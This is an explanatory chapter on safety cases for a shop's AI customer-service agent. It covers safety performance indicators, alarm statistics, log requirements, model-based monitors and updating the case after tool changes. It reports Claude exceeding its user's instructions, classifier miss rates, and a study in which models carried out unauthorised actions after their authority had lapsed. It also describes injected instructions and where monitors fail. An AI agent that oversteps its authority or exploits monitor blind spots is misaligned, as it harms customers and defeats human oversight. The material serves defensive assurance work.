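Looking for defeaters takes many hours of expert time, so researchers have tried giving the task to language models. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) describes CoDefeater, a 2024 method by Gohar and colleagues, as a preliminary success. It also gives detailed results from a 2024 study by Viger and colleagues that tested whether model-generated defeaters were any good.

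Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 produce 172 defeaters for nine parts of two safety cases, 75 for a car's adaptive cruise control and 97 for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. Two reviewers scored each defeater separately on whether it identified a flaw, where in the argument the flaw lay, and why it mattered. For each of these, a score of 0 meant missing or unusable, 1 meant generic, and 2 meant specific and reasonable.

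Rohlinger and colleagues measured the reviewers' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching scores and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
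|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Place | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Reason | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Each of the two reviewers gave the top score to between 67% and 73% of the reasons, depending on the safety case, but often not to the same ones. For cruise control, their scores matched on 42 of the 75 reasons, about as many as chance would produce. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may write better defeaters. But a developer still needs a way to separate good defeaters from bad ones, and the two reviewers could not do this consistently.

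Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the scoring. It learned mainly from defeaters on which the reviewers had agreed, and was tested on 92 others, most of which the reviewers had scored differently. The team reports an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. This figure appears to count a score as correct if it matches either reviewer's, which is generous when one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2. Against one reviewer at a time, the program scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It gave the top score 169 times out of 184, counting flaws and reasons together. The published score counts and kappas imply that a program giving everything the top score would have matched at least one reviewer about 93% of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence that the program can recognise a good defeater.

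A more basic objection is that these searches may look for the wrong thing. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025), examined whether any science supported the enthusiasm for AI in certification. Rohlinger and colleagues report that Graydon found some of this work had redefined defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in an argument. A generic search for such defeaters may therefore not replace a proper safety analysis.

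A language model asked for doubts about the shop's claim C2 might suggest that the payment service could fail. That is a reasonable concern, but it does not weaken the argument for C2, because a service that is down makes no payments. The shop found the double refund because its hazard analysis examined each tool call in turn. A model might suggest the same fault, but a long list of suggestions does not show that anyone has examined every call.

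Searching for defeaters may also benefit the people who do it. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) raises the possibility that people produce good cases because they struggle with them. If so, a team given a finished list of defeaters may understand its own system less well than one that had to work them out. The shop can reduce that risk by having its staff write their own list before reading the machine's.

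## Monitoring indicators and the claims they test

A defeater that is false when the shop launches its agent can become true a month later. For example, the database provider may rewrite a tool description, or staff may start approving refund requests without reading them. Tests run before launch cannot detect such changes, so the shop has to take measurements while the agent is in use. It also has to decide in advance which results would count against which part of its safety case.

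The best-developed method for doing this comes from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard is claim-based and prescribes the topics that a safety case must address. It requires the developer to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to keep testing the case against data from real use. An online shop does not have to follow UL 4600, but the method suits the shop because it starts from the claims in a safety case, whatever kind of machine they are about.

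### What makes a metric a safety performance indicator

A key performance indicator (KPI) measures how well a product does its job. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, give the example of how smoothly a driverless car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with how often the car crashes. ANSI/UL 4600 described an SPI in general terms as a performance metric related to safety, which made it tempting to call such KPIs SPIs.

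Koopman and Kane therefore proposed a narrower definition, in which an SPI is a measured value that the developer compares with a threshold to test a particular claim in the safety case. A value on the right side of the threshold supports the claim, while one on the wrong side means the claim is false and the safety case needs repair. A measurement without both a threshold and a claim is not an SPI. For example, a camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be good enough in a car whose other sensors detect them but dangerous in a car without such sensors, so the 1% has to be compared with a limit set for that car. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes this definition as the standard's own.

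At the shop, the average time to answer a customer is a KPI. The number of actions that a safeguard blocks is also only a metric until somebody sets a limit for it. In its account of Auto Mode, the classifier that checks Claude Code's tool calls, Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a blocked action, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful. A classifier that blocked harmless actions could produce the same figure, and no stated claim would become false if the figure doubled.

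An SPI value within its threshold is weaker evidence for a claim than a breach is against it. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its SPI shows no breach, because an SPI seldom catches every violation. If the shop counted only reported misdirected emails, it would miss those that recipients deleted without reporting.

The rule that a breach makes the claim false works well for claims that allow no exceptions. One unapproved refund of £140 refutes C2. But C1 allows one unapproved send per 100,000 outward actions, so a single misdirected email does not refute it. Koopman and Kane discuss the same difficulty with a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. When a car has such an incident, the company has to examine the whole fleet's record to see whether it was the one allowed for or part of a trend. A breach is evidence against a claim like C1 rather than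 proof that it is false, and the shop can calculate how strong that evidence is.

### Warnings and results

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that SPIs can use the same technology as controls such as the shop's gate. Software can check a critical claim while the system runs and intervene if something is about to violate it, as the gate does for C2. For a less critical claim, it can just record the violations. Their example is a driverless car that should never hit a pedestrian and also tries to stay a metre away from pedestrians. Coming within a metre hurts nobody, but a car that does it often may have dirty sensors. If the whole fleet does it often, the design or the safety case is probably at fault.

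The metre is a leading indicator because it gives warning before anyone is hurt. A lagging indicator, such as the number of collisions, records harm that has already happened. UL 4600 does not accept a set made up only of lagging indicators. Leading indicators are also useful to the shop because C1 allows so few unapproved sends that it could take weeks to collect enough of them to notice a problem.

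Safety performance indicators (SPIs) predate driverless cars. Aviation uses them for flight operations, and the OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators* gives enterprises a seven-step process for setting up an SPI programme. Lee and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI systems, linking the claims in a safety case to live metrics.

### From an assumption to an indicator

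The shop can derive an indicator in five steps. Here it does so for the assumption that staff examine a refund before they approve it, with invented figures:

1. **Pick a claim or an assumption.** C2 guarantees that a large refund has an approval, but the approval protects nobody unless a person has considered the request.
2. **Work out what somebody would observe if it were false.** Staff would approve some requests faster than anyone could read them.
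3. **Choose the log field.** The approval system records when a request appears on the screen and when the person decides.
4. **Set a threshold and a window.** In a timed trial, nobody manages to open the order and read the customer's message in under ten seconds. Staff decide about 210 requests a week, and the shop allows ten of these decisions to be faster than that, because some requests are obvious duplicates.
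5. **Name the person who responds.** The refunds manager receives the alert and has to find out why staff are hurrying.

The second step matters most, because the easiest thing to measure is often the wrong one. The share of requests that staff approve is weak evidence of attention, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many of them click without reading. Its stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The time staff take is a better sign of attention, but they could still wait eleven seconds and approve without reading, so the shop also plants requests that they should refuse.

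The third step can go wrong if the log comes from the control the shop is checking. A refund that reached the payment service without passing through the gate would make C2 false, but it would not appear in the gate's log. The shop therefore compares the payment service's statement with the approval records. Any refund above £100 without a matching approval refutes C2.

The number of refused refund calls is harder to interpret. A refusal shows that the gate worked, which supports C2. But the shop instructs the agent to ask staff for approval before it calls the refund tool for a large amount, so a refusal also means that the model called the tool without approval. A sudden rise could mean that an attacker has found wording that works on the model and that only the gate is stopping the attack. To use the number as an SPI, the shop has to add a subclaim under C3 that the agent rarely proposes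 a refund that policy forbids.

The table gives the shop's full set. All of its thresholds are invented.

| Indicator | Kind | What a breach counts against | Log field | Threshold and window | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed tool descriptions | Leading | Assumption that the model receives the approved descriptions (C1, C3) | Tool list at the start of each session | Any difference from the saved copy | Engineer on duty |
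| Newly granted permissions | Leading | Assumptions about who holds the payment credentials and who can create approvals (C2) | Permission records of the three services and the approval system | Any grant missing from the approved list, checked hourly | Administrator |
| Refused calls | Leading | Claim that the agent seldom proposes a forbidden refund (C3) | Gate's decision and reason | More than 15 in a week | Engineer on duty |
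| Approvals given within ten seconds | Leading | Assumption that staff examine refunds (purpose of C2) | Times of display and decision | More than 10 in a week | Refunds manager |
| Unapproved sends | Lagging | C1 | Recipients, message text and addresses on record | Four or more in 30 days | Head of customer service |
| Large refunds without approval | Lagging | C2 | Payment statement and approval records | Any | Finance manager |
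| Time to reversal | Lagging | C4 | Times of the harmful action and of the last step in reversing it | Any above 60 minutes | Head of customer service |

The shop has to measure the time to reversal from when the agent sends the wrong email, not from when somebody notices it. Otherwise, it could meet C4 on paper with a fault that went unseen for three days. Even then, the indicator covers only failures that somebody eventually finds, so a shop that found none would have a perfect record. To test C4 properly, the shop has to stage failures, for example by sending a misdirected message to an address of its own and timing the response. Some of these tests should take place at night, when the agent is working but the head of customer service is not.

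### When four events should raise an alarm

The threshold for unapproved sends needs some arithmetic. In 30 days the agent takes 120,000 outward actions, so at the highest rate that C1 allows, the expected number of unapproved sends is 1.2. The actual number will vary by chance. If the events are independent of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count, and the chance of seeing four or more when the expected number is λ is:

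P(4 or more) = 1 − *e*<sup>−λ</sup> × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

When the agent is running exactly at its limit, λ is 1.2 and the chance of a false alarm in a month is about 3.4%. If the true rate rises to ten times the limit, λ is 12 and the chance of an alarm is about 99.8%.

Those figures hold only if the shop detects every unapproved send. If its monitor detects only half, a tenfold rise produces six detected events on average, and the chance of an alarm falls to about 85%. The chance of a false alarm also falls, to about 0.3%.

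| Alarm at | False alarm at the limit | Catches a threefold rise | Catches a tenfold rise | Catches a tenfold rise, half the events seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 12.1% | 69.7% | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| 4 or more | 3.4% | 48.5% | 99.8% | 84.9% |
| 5 or more | 0.8% | 29.4% | 99.2% | 71.5% |

The alarm is poor at catching moderate rises. An agent that misdirects email at three times the permitted rate would trigger no alarm in a 30-day window about half the time. A 90-day window is more sensitive. At the permitted rate, the expected number of misdirected emails over 90 days is 3.6. An alarm set at eight or more has a similar false-alarm chance, about 3.1%, but catches a threefold rise about 84% of the time. The shop can run both windows, using the short one to detect sudden failure and the long one to detect gradual decline.

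Three unapproved sends in 90 days, the number C1 allows, would be a bad alarm threshold because an agent running exactly at the permitted rate would exceed it by chance in about 48% of 90-day periods.

With a 3.4% chance of a false alarm in each 30-day window, an agent at its limit has about a one in three chance of setting off at least one over twelve separate windows. The chance is higher if the shop recalculates the total every day. This is tolerable if an alarm leads to an investigation, but it would be expensive if every alarm shut down customer service for a week.

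How much an alarm should change the shop's opinion depends on what it believed before. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 95% chance that the agent is at its limit and a 5% chance that the rate is ten times higher. After an alarm, the chance of the higher rate is:

(0.05 × 0.998) / (0.05 × 0.998 + 0.95 × 0.034) ≈ 61%

After one alarm, therefore, a change that had seemed very unlikely becomes the more likely explanation, but there is still a substantial chance that nothing has changed. The shop would learn more from reading the four emails than from the calculation. If all four went to the same stranger, the events were not independent, and the shop has probably found an attack.

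The alarm also takes time to trigger. At ten times the limit, the agent makes an unapproved send every two and a half days on average, so the fourth occurs after about ten days. C4 still requires the shop to reverse each failure within an hour, whether or not the total has reached a threshold.

### What a quiet period proves

C1's risk bound requires 300,000 actions without an unapproved send, which would take 75 days at 4,000 actions a day. One failure would extend this to about 119 days. If the monitor detects only half the failures, the shop would need 150 days without a detected one.

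Most agents that only narrowly satisfy C1 would fail this test. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of 75 clean days, while one ten times better has a 74% chance. The shop can therefore expect to establish C1 from field data only if the agent is much safer than the claim requires.

The shop would also have to collect the 75 days of evidence after the launch, so that evidence cannot justify launching. The shop could start with a tenth of its mail to limit the harm, but it would then need 750 days to collect the same evidence. It could also have staff read every reply before it goes out and count the drafts that would have broken the policy. That would protect customers and collect evidence at full speed, but staff would have to read 3,700 emails a day.

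Bloomfield and Rushby describe how other evidence can reduce the operating time needed to support a prediction. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* without failure. If they have also examined its design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same record supports a prediction of about 10*n* further hours. A developer can then deploy a system with evidence that supports its first year of use, and use that year's record to support the next.

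The multiplier depends on understanding how the system works. The shop can claim that understanding for the gate, whose code is short enough to examine, but not for the model. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which an update to the agent would call into question. Koopman objects that such a scheme exposes early users to more risk than later ones, though Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it where the initial confidence is justified. At the shop, the early users would be customers who did not know they were taking part.

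### Forty flags a day

Fixed rules can detect some of the shop's failures, such as a refund without an approval. An unapproved send is harder to detect because somebody has to judge whose data the email contains, and the agent may have paraphrased that data. The shop could use a second language model to monitor each action and flag suspicious ones for staff.

If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, staff would have 40 false flags to review each day at 4,000 actions a day. At C1's limit there is one real unapproved send every 25 days, so staff would read about 1,000 false flags for each real one. Monitors of rare events generally have this problem, even if they catch every harmful action, because there are so many more harmless actions to flag by mistake.

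At three minutes each (another invented figure), the reviews would take two hours a day. The bigger problem is that the reviewer's attention would decline. In an Anthropic experiment, paid software testers blocked a dangerous command placed among ordinary permission prompts about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The shop's reviewer would reach the fiftieth flag on the second day.

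The monitor's detection rate is therefore only one factor in what the shop actually notices. If the monitor reads 80% of the messages, flags 83% of the unapproved sends among them, and staff recognise 75% of those as real, the shop finds about half of them:

0.80 × 0.83 × 0.75 ≈ 0.50

This is how a shop with a fairly good monitor can end up in the last column of the alarm table.

Ordinary code can clear many emails before they reach the monitor. Suppose that in 90% of conversations the agent has read only one customer's record and replies only to the address on that record. As long as each conversation starts with an empty context, such a reply cannot contain another customer's data, and no language model needs to read it. That leaves 370 emails a day for the monitor, with about four false flags. With so few false flags, the shop can lower the monitor's flagging threshold, which raises both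 its detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

A detection rate is meaningless without its false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every failure. Huang therefore treats a monitor's result as a detection rate at a given false-alarm rate, and only for the kind of event its training labels cover.

### What the logs have to contain

An indicator can only use what the system has recorded. Huang proves a simple version of this: if two runs leave identical logs but only one broke a rule, no checker that relies on the log can be right about both. The shop can test each indicator by asking whether a harmless event and a harmful one could leave the same entry.

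For C1, a log that held only the recipient's address and the time would fail, because a correct reply and a leak could produce identical entries. To decide whether an email was an unapproved send, somebody needs:

- every recipient, including people copied in;
- the full text of the message;
- the address that wrote in;
- the records that the agent had read in that conversation;
- the address on each record at the moment of sending, because the customer may have changed it since.

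Huang also keeps proposed calls separate from executed ones. If the shop logged only completed refunds, it could not count refused calls, and if it logged only the model's proposals, it could not tell blocked refunds from paid ones. The shop needs to record the model's call, the gate's decision and reason, and the payment service's response under one reference number.

Each entry also needs to record the version of the system that produced it. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires developers to link SPI data to the configuration that produced it. For the shop, the configuration is the model name, the instructions, the tool descriptions and the gate's rules in force at the time. Without this record, the shop could add up 75 clean days from three different deployments and wrongly conclude that it had established C1 for the current one.

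Investigators also need to be able to trust the log after a failure. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by specialists from Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The specialists advise companies to send every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what led the agent to act. Bloomfield and Rushby note that logging may deserve the same care as the functions that prevent harm, and point to Britain's Post Office scandal, where it was hard to prove that the Horizon computer system had failed.

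A complete log is itself a hazard because it holds a copy of every customer record the agent has read. Anyone who can read the log could cause loss L1 without using the agent. The shop should block the agent from accessing the log, restrict access to the staff who investigate alerts, and delete entries that are no longer needed for any indicator or inquiry.

### What a model-based monitor can miss

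Anthropic's two accounts of Auto Mode give the most detailed published figures on a monitor in everyday use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. One component scans the text that tools return and warns the agent if it finds signs of an attack. A separate classifier checks the agent's actions in two stages. A fast filter that errs towards blocking runs first, and a slower stage then examines whatever the filter has flagged.

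Adding the second stage to the filter reduced false alarms but let more harmful actions through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with the full process.

Anthropic later published results from tests of newer versions. The miss rates vary with the kind of failure:

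| Test | Cases | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, before changes to the classifier | Not stated | 12% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after the changes | Not stated | 7% |

The 17% comes from the most realistic cases but also from the fewest. If the 52 cases were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are therefore absent, and a monitor may well miss those more often. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on the website BestHub, describes a separate stress test with deliberately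 ambiguous requests, in which the classifier missed most of the harmful actions.

If the false-alarm rate of 0.4% held at the shop, staff would get 16 false flags a day. Over 30 days, they would review about 480 false flags to find one real unapproved send.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to Claude overwriting its history. The shop's monitor could make the same mistake with a message such as "please send everything to my new address". The message looks like permission, but the monitor cannot verify that the customer wrote it.

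A monitor's inputs also limit what it can detect. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the text that tools return because an attacker may have hidden instructions in it. The drawback, which Anthropic accepts, is that when a tool call names a job to cancel, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

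The shop cannot copy this arrangement, because its customers' requests arrive in the same emails that may carry an attack. The attack may also influence a monitor that reads the email, but without reading it the monitor cannot judge whether the reply answers the question. The monitor doesn't need the email for C1, because the policy depends only on who wrote in, whose data the reply contains and where the reply is going, but it would need the email to judge whether a refund was due.

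Monitoring is also limited by which actions it covers. Auto Mode lets Claude read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without consulting the classifier, because such actions seldom do lasting harm. At the shop, however, reading is part of the danger. If an agent suddenly looks up 500 customers, the lookups may be the only warning before it sends their data out, and a monitor that examined only outward actions would not detect them.

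Wider monitoring coverage takes time and money. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, partly to extend its monitoring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the new system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

These sources contain much less about response times. Auto Mode checks a call before it takes effect, so a detected failure needs no reversal. Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives the time between a missed action and its discovery. The guidance in Help Net Security proposes measuring how many minutes a weakness stays open to attack before controls contain it. Since agents act in milliseconds, it also recommends circuit breakers that suspend an agent once it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm.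 The shop could safely set a breaker to trip when a tool description changes, but one that tripped on every flag from a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would stop the agent 40 times a day.

The guidance also recommends collecting at least 30 days of ordinary behaviour before adjusting the detection rules. The shop needs this baseline to know whether 15 refused calls in a week is unusual. But the agent is already working during those 30 days, so an attack in that period could become part of the baseline. Until the baseline is complete, the shop has to rely on indicators that don't need one, such as any new permission or any large refund without an approval.

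### Checking the indicators themselves

Because a claim can fail without a breach, the shop needs some way of telling whether its indicators work. Ratiu and colleagues treat the use of SPIs as an argument with defeaters of its own: the set may leave gaps, a warning may come too late, or the response may not work. For these they propose meta-SPIs, which are indicators about the indicators. At the shop, four of them would look for the following:

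- An unapproved send occurs although no leading indicator gave a warning. The set has a gap.
- An indicator is breached again before staff have finished investigating the previous breach. The staff are overloaded.
- Staff investigate a breach and cannot find its cause. The logs probably lack something.
- The same indicator is breached again after the shop thought it had fixed the problem. The repair did not work.

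Ratiu and colleagues call their set of indicators incomplete, and they had not yet tested it on a working system when they wrote. The first indicator also depends on somebody noticing an unapproved send, so it cannot reveal a failure that the whole set missed.

Planted failures can fill part of that gap. The shop can prepare emails that break the policy and have the agent's software send them to addresses the shop owns. If the monitor and the staff catch all 60 out of 60, the zero-failure formula puts the miss rate below about 5%, but only for the kinds of failure that were planted. Checking a random sample of unflagged emails would hardly help because, at C1's limit, a sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of containing even one unapproved send.

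The leading indicators need a similar test, because they are meant to predict harm. UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing the predictions from leading measurements with later lagging measurements, and correcting the predictions. A company with a thousand cars may have enough incidents for that. The shop expects at most about 15 unapproved sends a year, too few to show whether hurried approvals or refused calls predict anything. It can instead use planted requests to check whether staff approve more of the bad ones in the weeks when they decide fastest. If they don't, either the ten-second threshold is wrong or the shop needs to measure something other than speed.

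## Updating the case when the agent or its connectors change

When the shop's program stops the agent because a tool description has changed, someone has to work out which parts of the safety case still hold and what the agent may do in the meantime.

Aircraft makers face the question of updating a safety case less often because they control the design. In the traditional practice that Lee and colleagues describe, the argument changes little until the next design change or certification cycle. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises a stricter traditional view, that an argument which needs updating after the system enters service was never valid. Few safety cases for agents could meet that standard, because several companies change an agent's parts at different times.

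| Change | Who makes it | Claims that lose support | Restriction until the shop has retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Model developer | C1, C3 | Keep the old version if the developer still offers it; otherwise staff approve every action |
| New instructions or refund policy | The shop | C1, C3 | Keep the old text |
| New tool or description | Service provider | C1, C3, and others depending on the tool | Hide and block the tool, or stop the agent |
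| Wider permission | Administrator or provider | Depends on the permission; C2 for payments | Withdraw the permission |
| Same tool, different behaviour | Service provider | C1, C2, C4 | Stop using that connector |

The shop can delay its own changes until it has tested them, but it may not learn of a provider's changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) warns that the meaning of a tool's interface can change without notice, so a claim made at release can become outdated even if the system never fails a release test. It recommends deciding in advance which changes invalidate evidence, which signals count as a warning, and how much to retest.

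Frequent changes also make it hard to collect evidence. Suppose the model changes twice a year, the shop's instructions change every month, and each of the three services changes twice a year (all invented figures). That is 20 changes a year, or one every 18 days on average. C1 needs at least 75 days without an unapproved send, and if the changes come at random, only about one gap in 60 lasts that long. The shop will almost never collect enough field evidence on a single configuration. It has to either show that a change does not affect C1, so that it can keep counting days across it, or redesign the agent so that C1 depends on fewer parts.

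### Dynamic safety cases

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a way to keep a safety argument current for as long as a system is in use, with an example from aviation. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a set of slides based on that paper, divides the work into four activities:

- **Identify** the sources of doubt in the case and link each one to something measurable.
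- **Monitor** those quantities during operation.
- **Analyse** the data and update confidence in the claims that depend on them.
- **Respond** by changing the system, the safety case or both.

The case is dynamic because it follows update rules that the engineers write beforehand. Habli gives two examples. If an argument assumes that air traffic stays below a certain density and the density rises above it, the first rule automatically removes every branch that depends on the assumption. The second gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold. At the shop, the first rule would suit a changed tool description, which a program can detect with certainty, but a person needs to investigate a gradual rise in hurried approvals.

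*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects safety indicators to a model of operational risk, so that measurements from operation revise the original risk assessment. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. But dynamic safety cases were still rarely used in practice as of December 2025, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues).

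AI researchers have adopted the practice of linking claims to live measurements. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the case after each round of design or testing, along with a validator for regulators and a registry of approved versions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, goes further and makes an agent's powers depend on the current evidence. The software records which evidence supports each claim and which claims justify each of the agent's powers. If a change undermines some of the evidence, the agent loses the powers that depended on it until new evidence supports the claims again. Its powers can never exceed a limit set by its owner.

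Shajari distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies. An accurate test report may not apply once the agent changes, or once its operating conditions change. For example, if a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets, those results don't apply during a crash, so the agent might have to trade smaller amounts or ask for approval. Shajari tested the design only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, which is little evidence of how it would work elsewhere.

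### Tracing a change through the argument

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* gives the most detailed procedure for working out what a change affects, though it predates AI agents with tool connectors. Kelly and McDermid developed the procedure at the University of York with funding from Rolls-Royce, whose safety engineers had trouble finding the indirect effects of changes in long text documents. Engineers use the links in a GSN diagram to trace a change's effects in the damage phase, then repair the argument in the recovery phase.

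Which parts of a safety case a change puts in doubt depends on where the change occurs. If someone challenges a piece of evidence, the doubt passes up to the goal it supports and then to the goals above. A changed assumption or context also puts in doubt everything below the point where it is attached. These rules deliberately overestimate the impact and show only what might be affected. An engineer then examines each element and decides whether it is actually affected. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for every "no impact" decision, since a wrong one could hide the real consequences of a change.

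One example is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within five seconds. Analysis of its code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. If engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool, the 2.7-second claim loses its support, which also casts doubt on the five-second claim that relies on it. The tests still support the five-second claim with time to spare, so the engineers can accept a weaker argument for a while or repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, they update the 2.7-second claim and leave the five-second claim unchanged.

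Independent evidence and a wide margin limited the damage to the safety case in this example, and the shop can plan for both. C2 depends on the gate, so a new model does not affect it. If the agent's true rate is one unapproved send per million actions, C1 remains true even after an update that raises the rate fivefold, although the shop would need new evidence to know that.

The procedure can miss effects of a change to an agent, because a diagram records how evidence supports claims but usually not how one piece of evidence depends on another. For instance, the shop's count of unapproved sends relies on the customer addresses in the database. If the database provider changes how it stores addresses, the count could be wrong, but the diagram has no arrow between the addresses and the count.

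Kelly and McDermid are concerned with repairing the argument. A company with a working agent also has to limit what the agent does while the argument is damaged. Combining their method with Shajari's gives six steps:

1. Detect the change.
2. Trace which assumptions and evidence depend on it.
3. Mark the affected claims as unsupported, which does not mean that they are false.
4. Restrict the agent to actions that the remaining claims still justify.
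5. Retest whatever the change put in doubt.
6. Reinstate the agent's powers, and record the new configuration as the approved one.

### A new tool that can change bank details

Suppose the shop's payment service sends each refund to the bank account it holds for the customer. One night the provider adds a tool to its MCP server that changes those bank details. It means to help shops whose customers have switched banks. (The example is invented.)

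At the start of the next session, the shop's program finds a tool that isn't on the saved list and alerts the engineer on duty. The permission check raises no alert because nobody has granted a new permission. The shop's existing token covers "manage payments", which the provider has decided includes bank details.

The engineer traces the change through the claims. The tests for C1 and C3 used the old tool list, and a model with an extra tool may behave differently. C3 also depends on what shop policy allows, and the policy does not mention bank details. The gate's tests for C2 covered only refund calls. For C4, the shop does not log a customer's old bank details, so it could not restore them.

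The engineer also records a "no impact" decision because the provider added a tool but no key, so the gate is still the only holder of the payment credentials.

**Mark.** All four claims are now unsupported.

The engineer restricts the agent by removing the new tool from the list the model receives and setting the gate to refuse any call to it. The model's context then matches the tested one. If test refunds with known answers also come out right, the old evidence applies again and the shop can return all four claims to their earlier status. The agent may be running again within the hour, and if the shop doesn't need the new tool, the process can end here.

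A gate that allows only tools on an approved list would have blocked the new tool from the start, while one that checks only refund amounts might have let it through. The shop should therefore have the gate block unknown tools by default.

**Retest.** Some customers change banks, so the shop decides to use the tool after all. Tracing is no longer enough, because it can find damage only to existing claims. Suppose an impostor emails to say that Mrs Green has a new account, and the agent updates her details. A week later an employee approves a genuine £140 refund, which is paid to the impostor. C2 is still true because the refund was approved, but the shop still owes Mrs Green £140.

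To find this, the shop has to repeat its hazard analysis for the new tool call. It adds the hazard that the payment service holds bank details the customer did not supply. It also adds a fifth claim, C5, that the agent changes bank details only if the customer has confirmed the change after logging in to the shop's website. The gate can check this against the website's records, as it checks refunds against approvals. The shop also adds the destination account to each refund approval.

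The new rules are also a change, and Kelly and McDermid warn that a repair can damage other parts of the argument. The shop sends forbidden calls to the revised gate, replays old mail with the longer tool list, and expands its set of attacks with emails that ask for new bank details.

**Reinstate.** For the first month, staff approve every change of bank details. The shop saves the new tool list and adds an indicator that compares changed accounts with customers' confirmations. It also restarts the count of clean days for C1, unless it can explain why the new tool doesn't affect the agent's email.

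### Approvals that outlive their reasons

An agent's powers can also change between an approval and the action. In Shajari's example, a trading agent queues an approved order, but new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit before the order goes out. A system that treats the queued order as already approved would still carry it out. Shajari gives each state of the agent's powers a version number, so a check just before the trade can reject an order approved under version 41 when the current version is 42.

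*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested this kind of check on agents recovering from errors. In 112 operations, the authority behind an action had expired or otherwise changed. Software that checked the authority again at the moment of action stopped all 112, while software that relied on the original approval stopped none. Legitimate recoveries still succeeded in all 32 test cases. The operations were scripted and ran on a local system, so the result is weak evidence of how the check would perform under the delays and failures of a large network.

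The agent is a poor safeguard when its permissions change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested whether five models would notice that their authority had changed during a task. Their instructions allowed them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held, and in 14 cases they had tools that could have revealed the change. Four models still finished with an unauthorised action in 8 to 13 of those cases, and the fifth did so in 6 of the 11 it answered. Every model did so in fewer cases when it was explicitly told of the change. The shop should therefore tell the agent when a permission changes, but rely on the gate to enforce the change.

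### The Runtime Assurance Contract

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) combines these ideas in a Runtime Assurance Contract, a written policy that determines how evidence changes an agent's authority during a task. The contract has six mandatory gates. The failures in the table are invented examples from the shop.

| Gate | Passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Policy allows the action, or a required review has approved it | The agent tries to change bank details without a confirmation |
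| Context | The information behind the action is fresh and traceable | The customer has changed address since the agent read the record |
| Evidence | The record of the step is complete and its sources are valid | The log does not show which email led to the refund |
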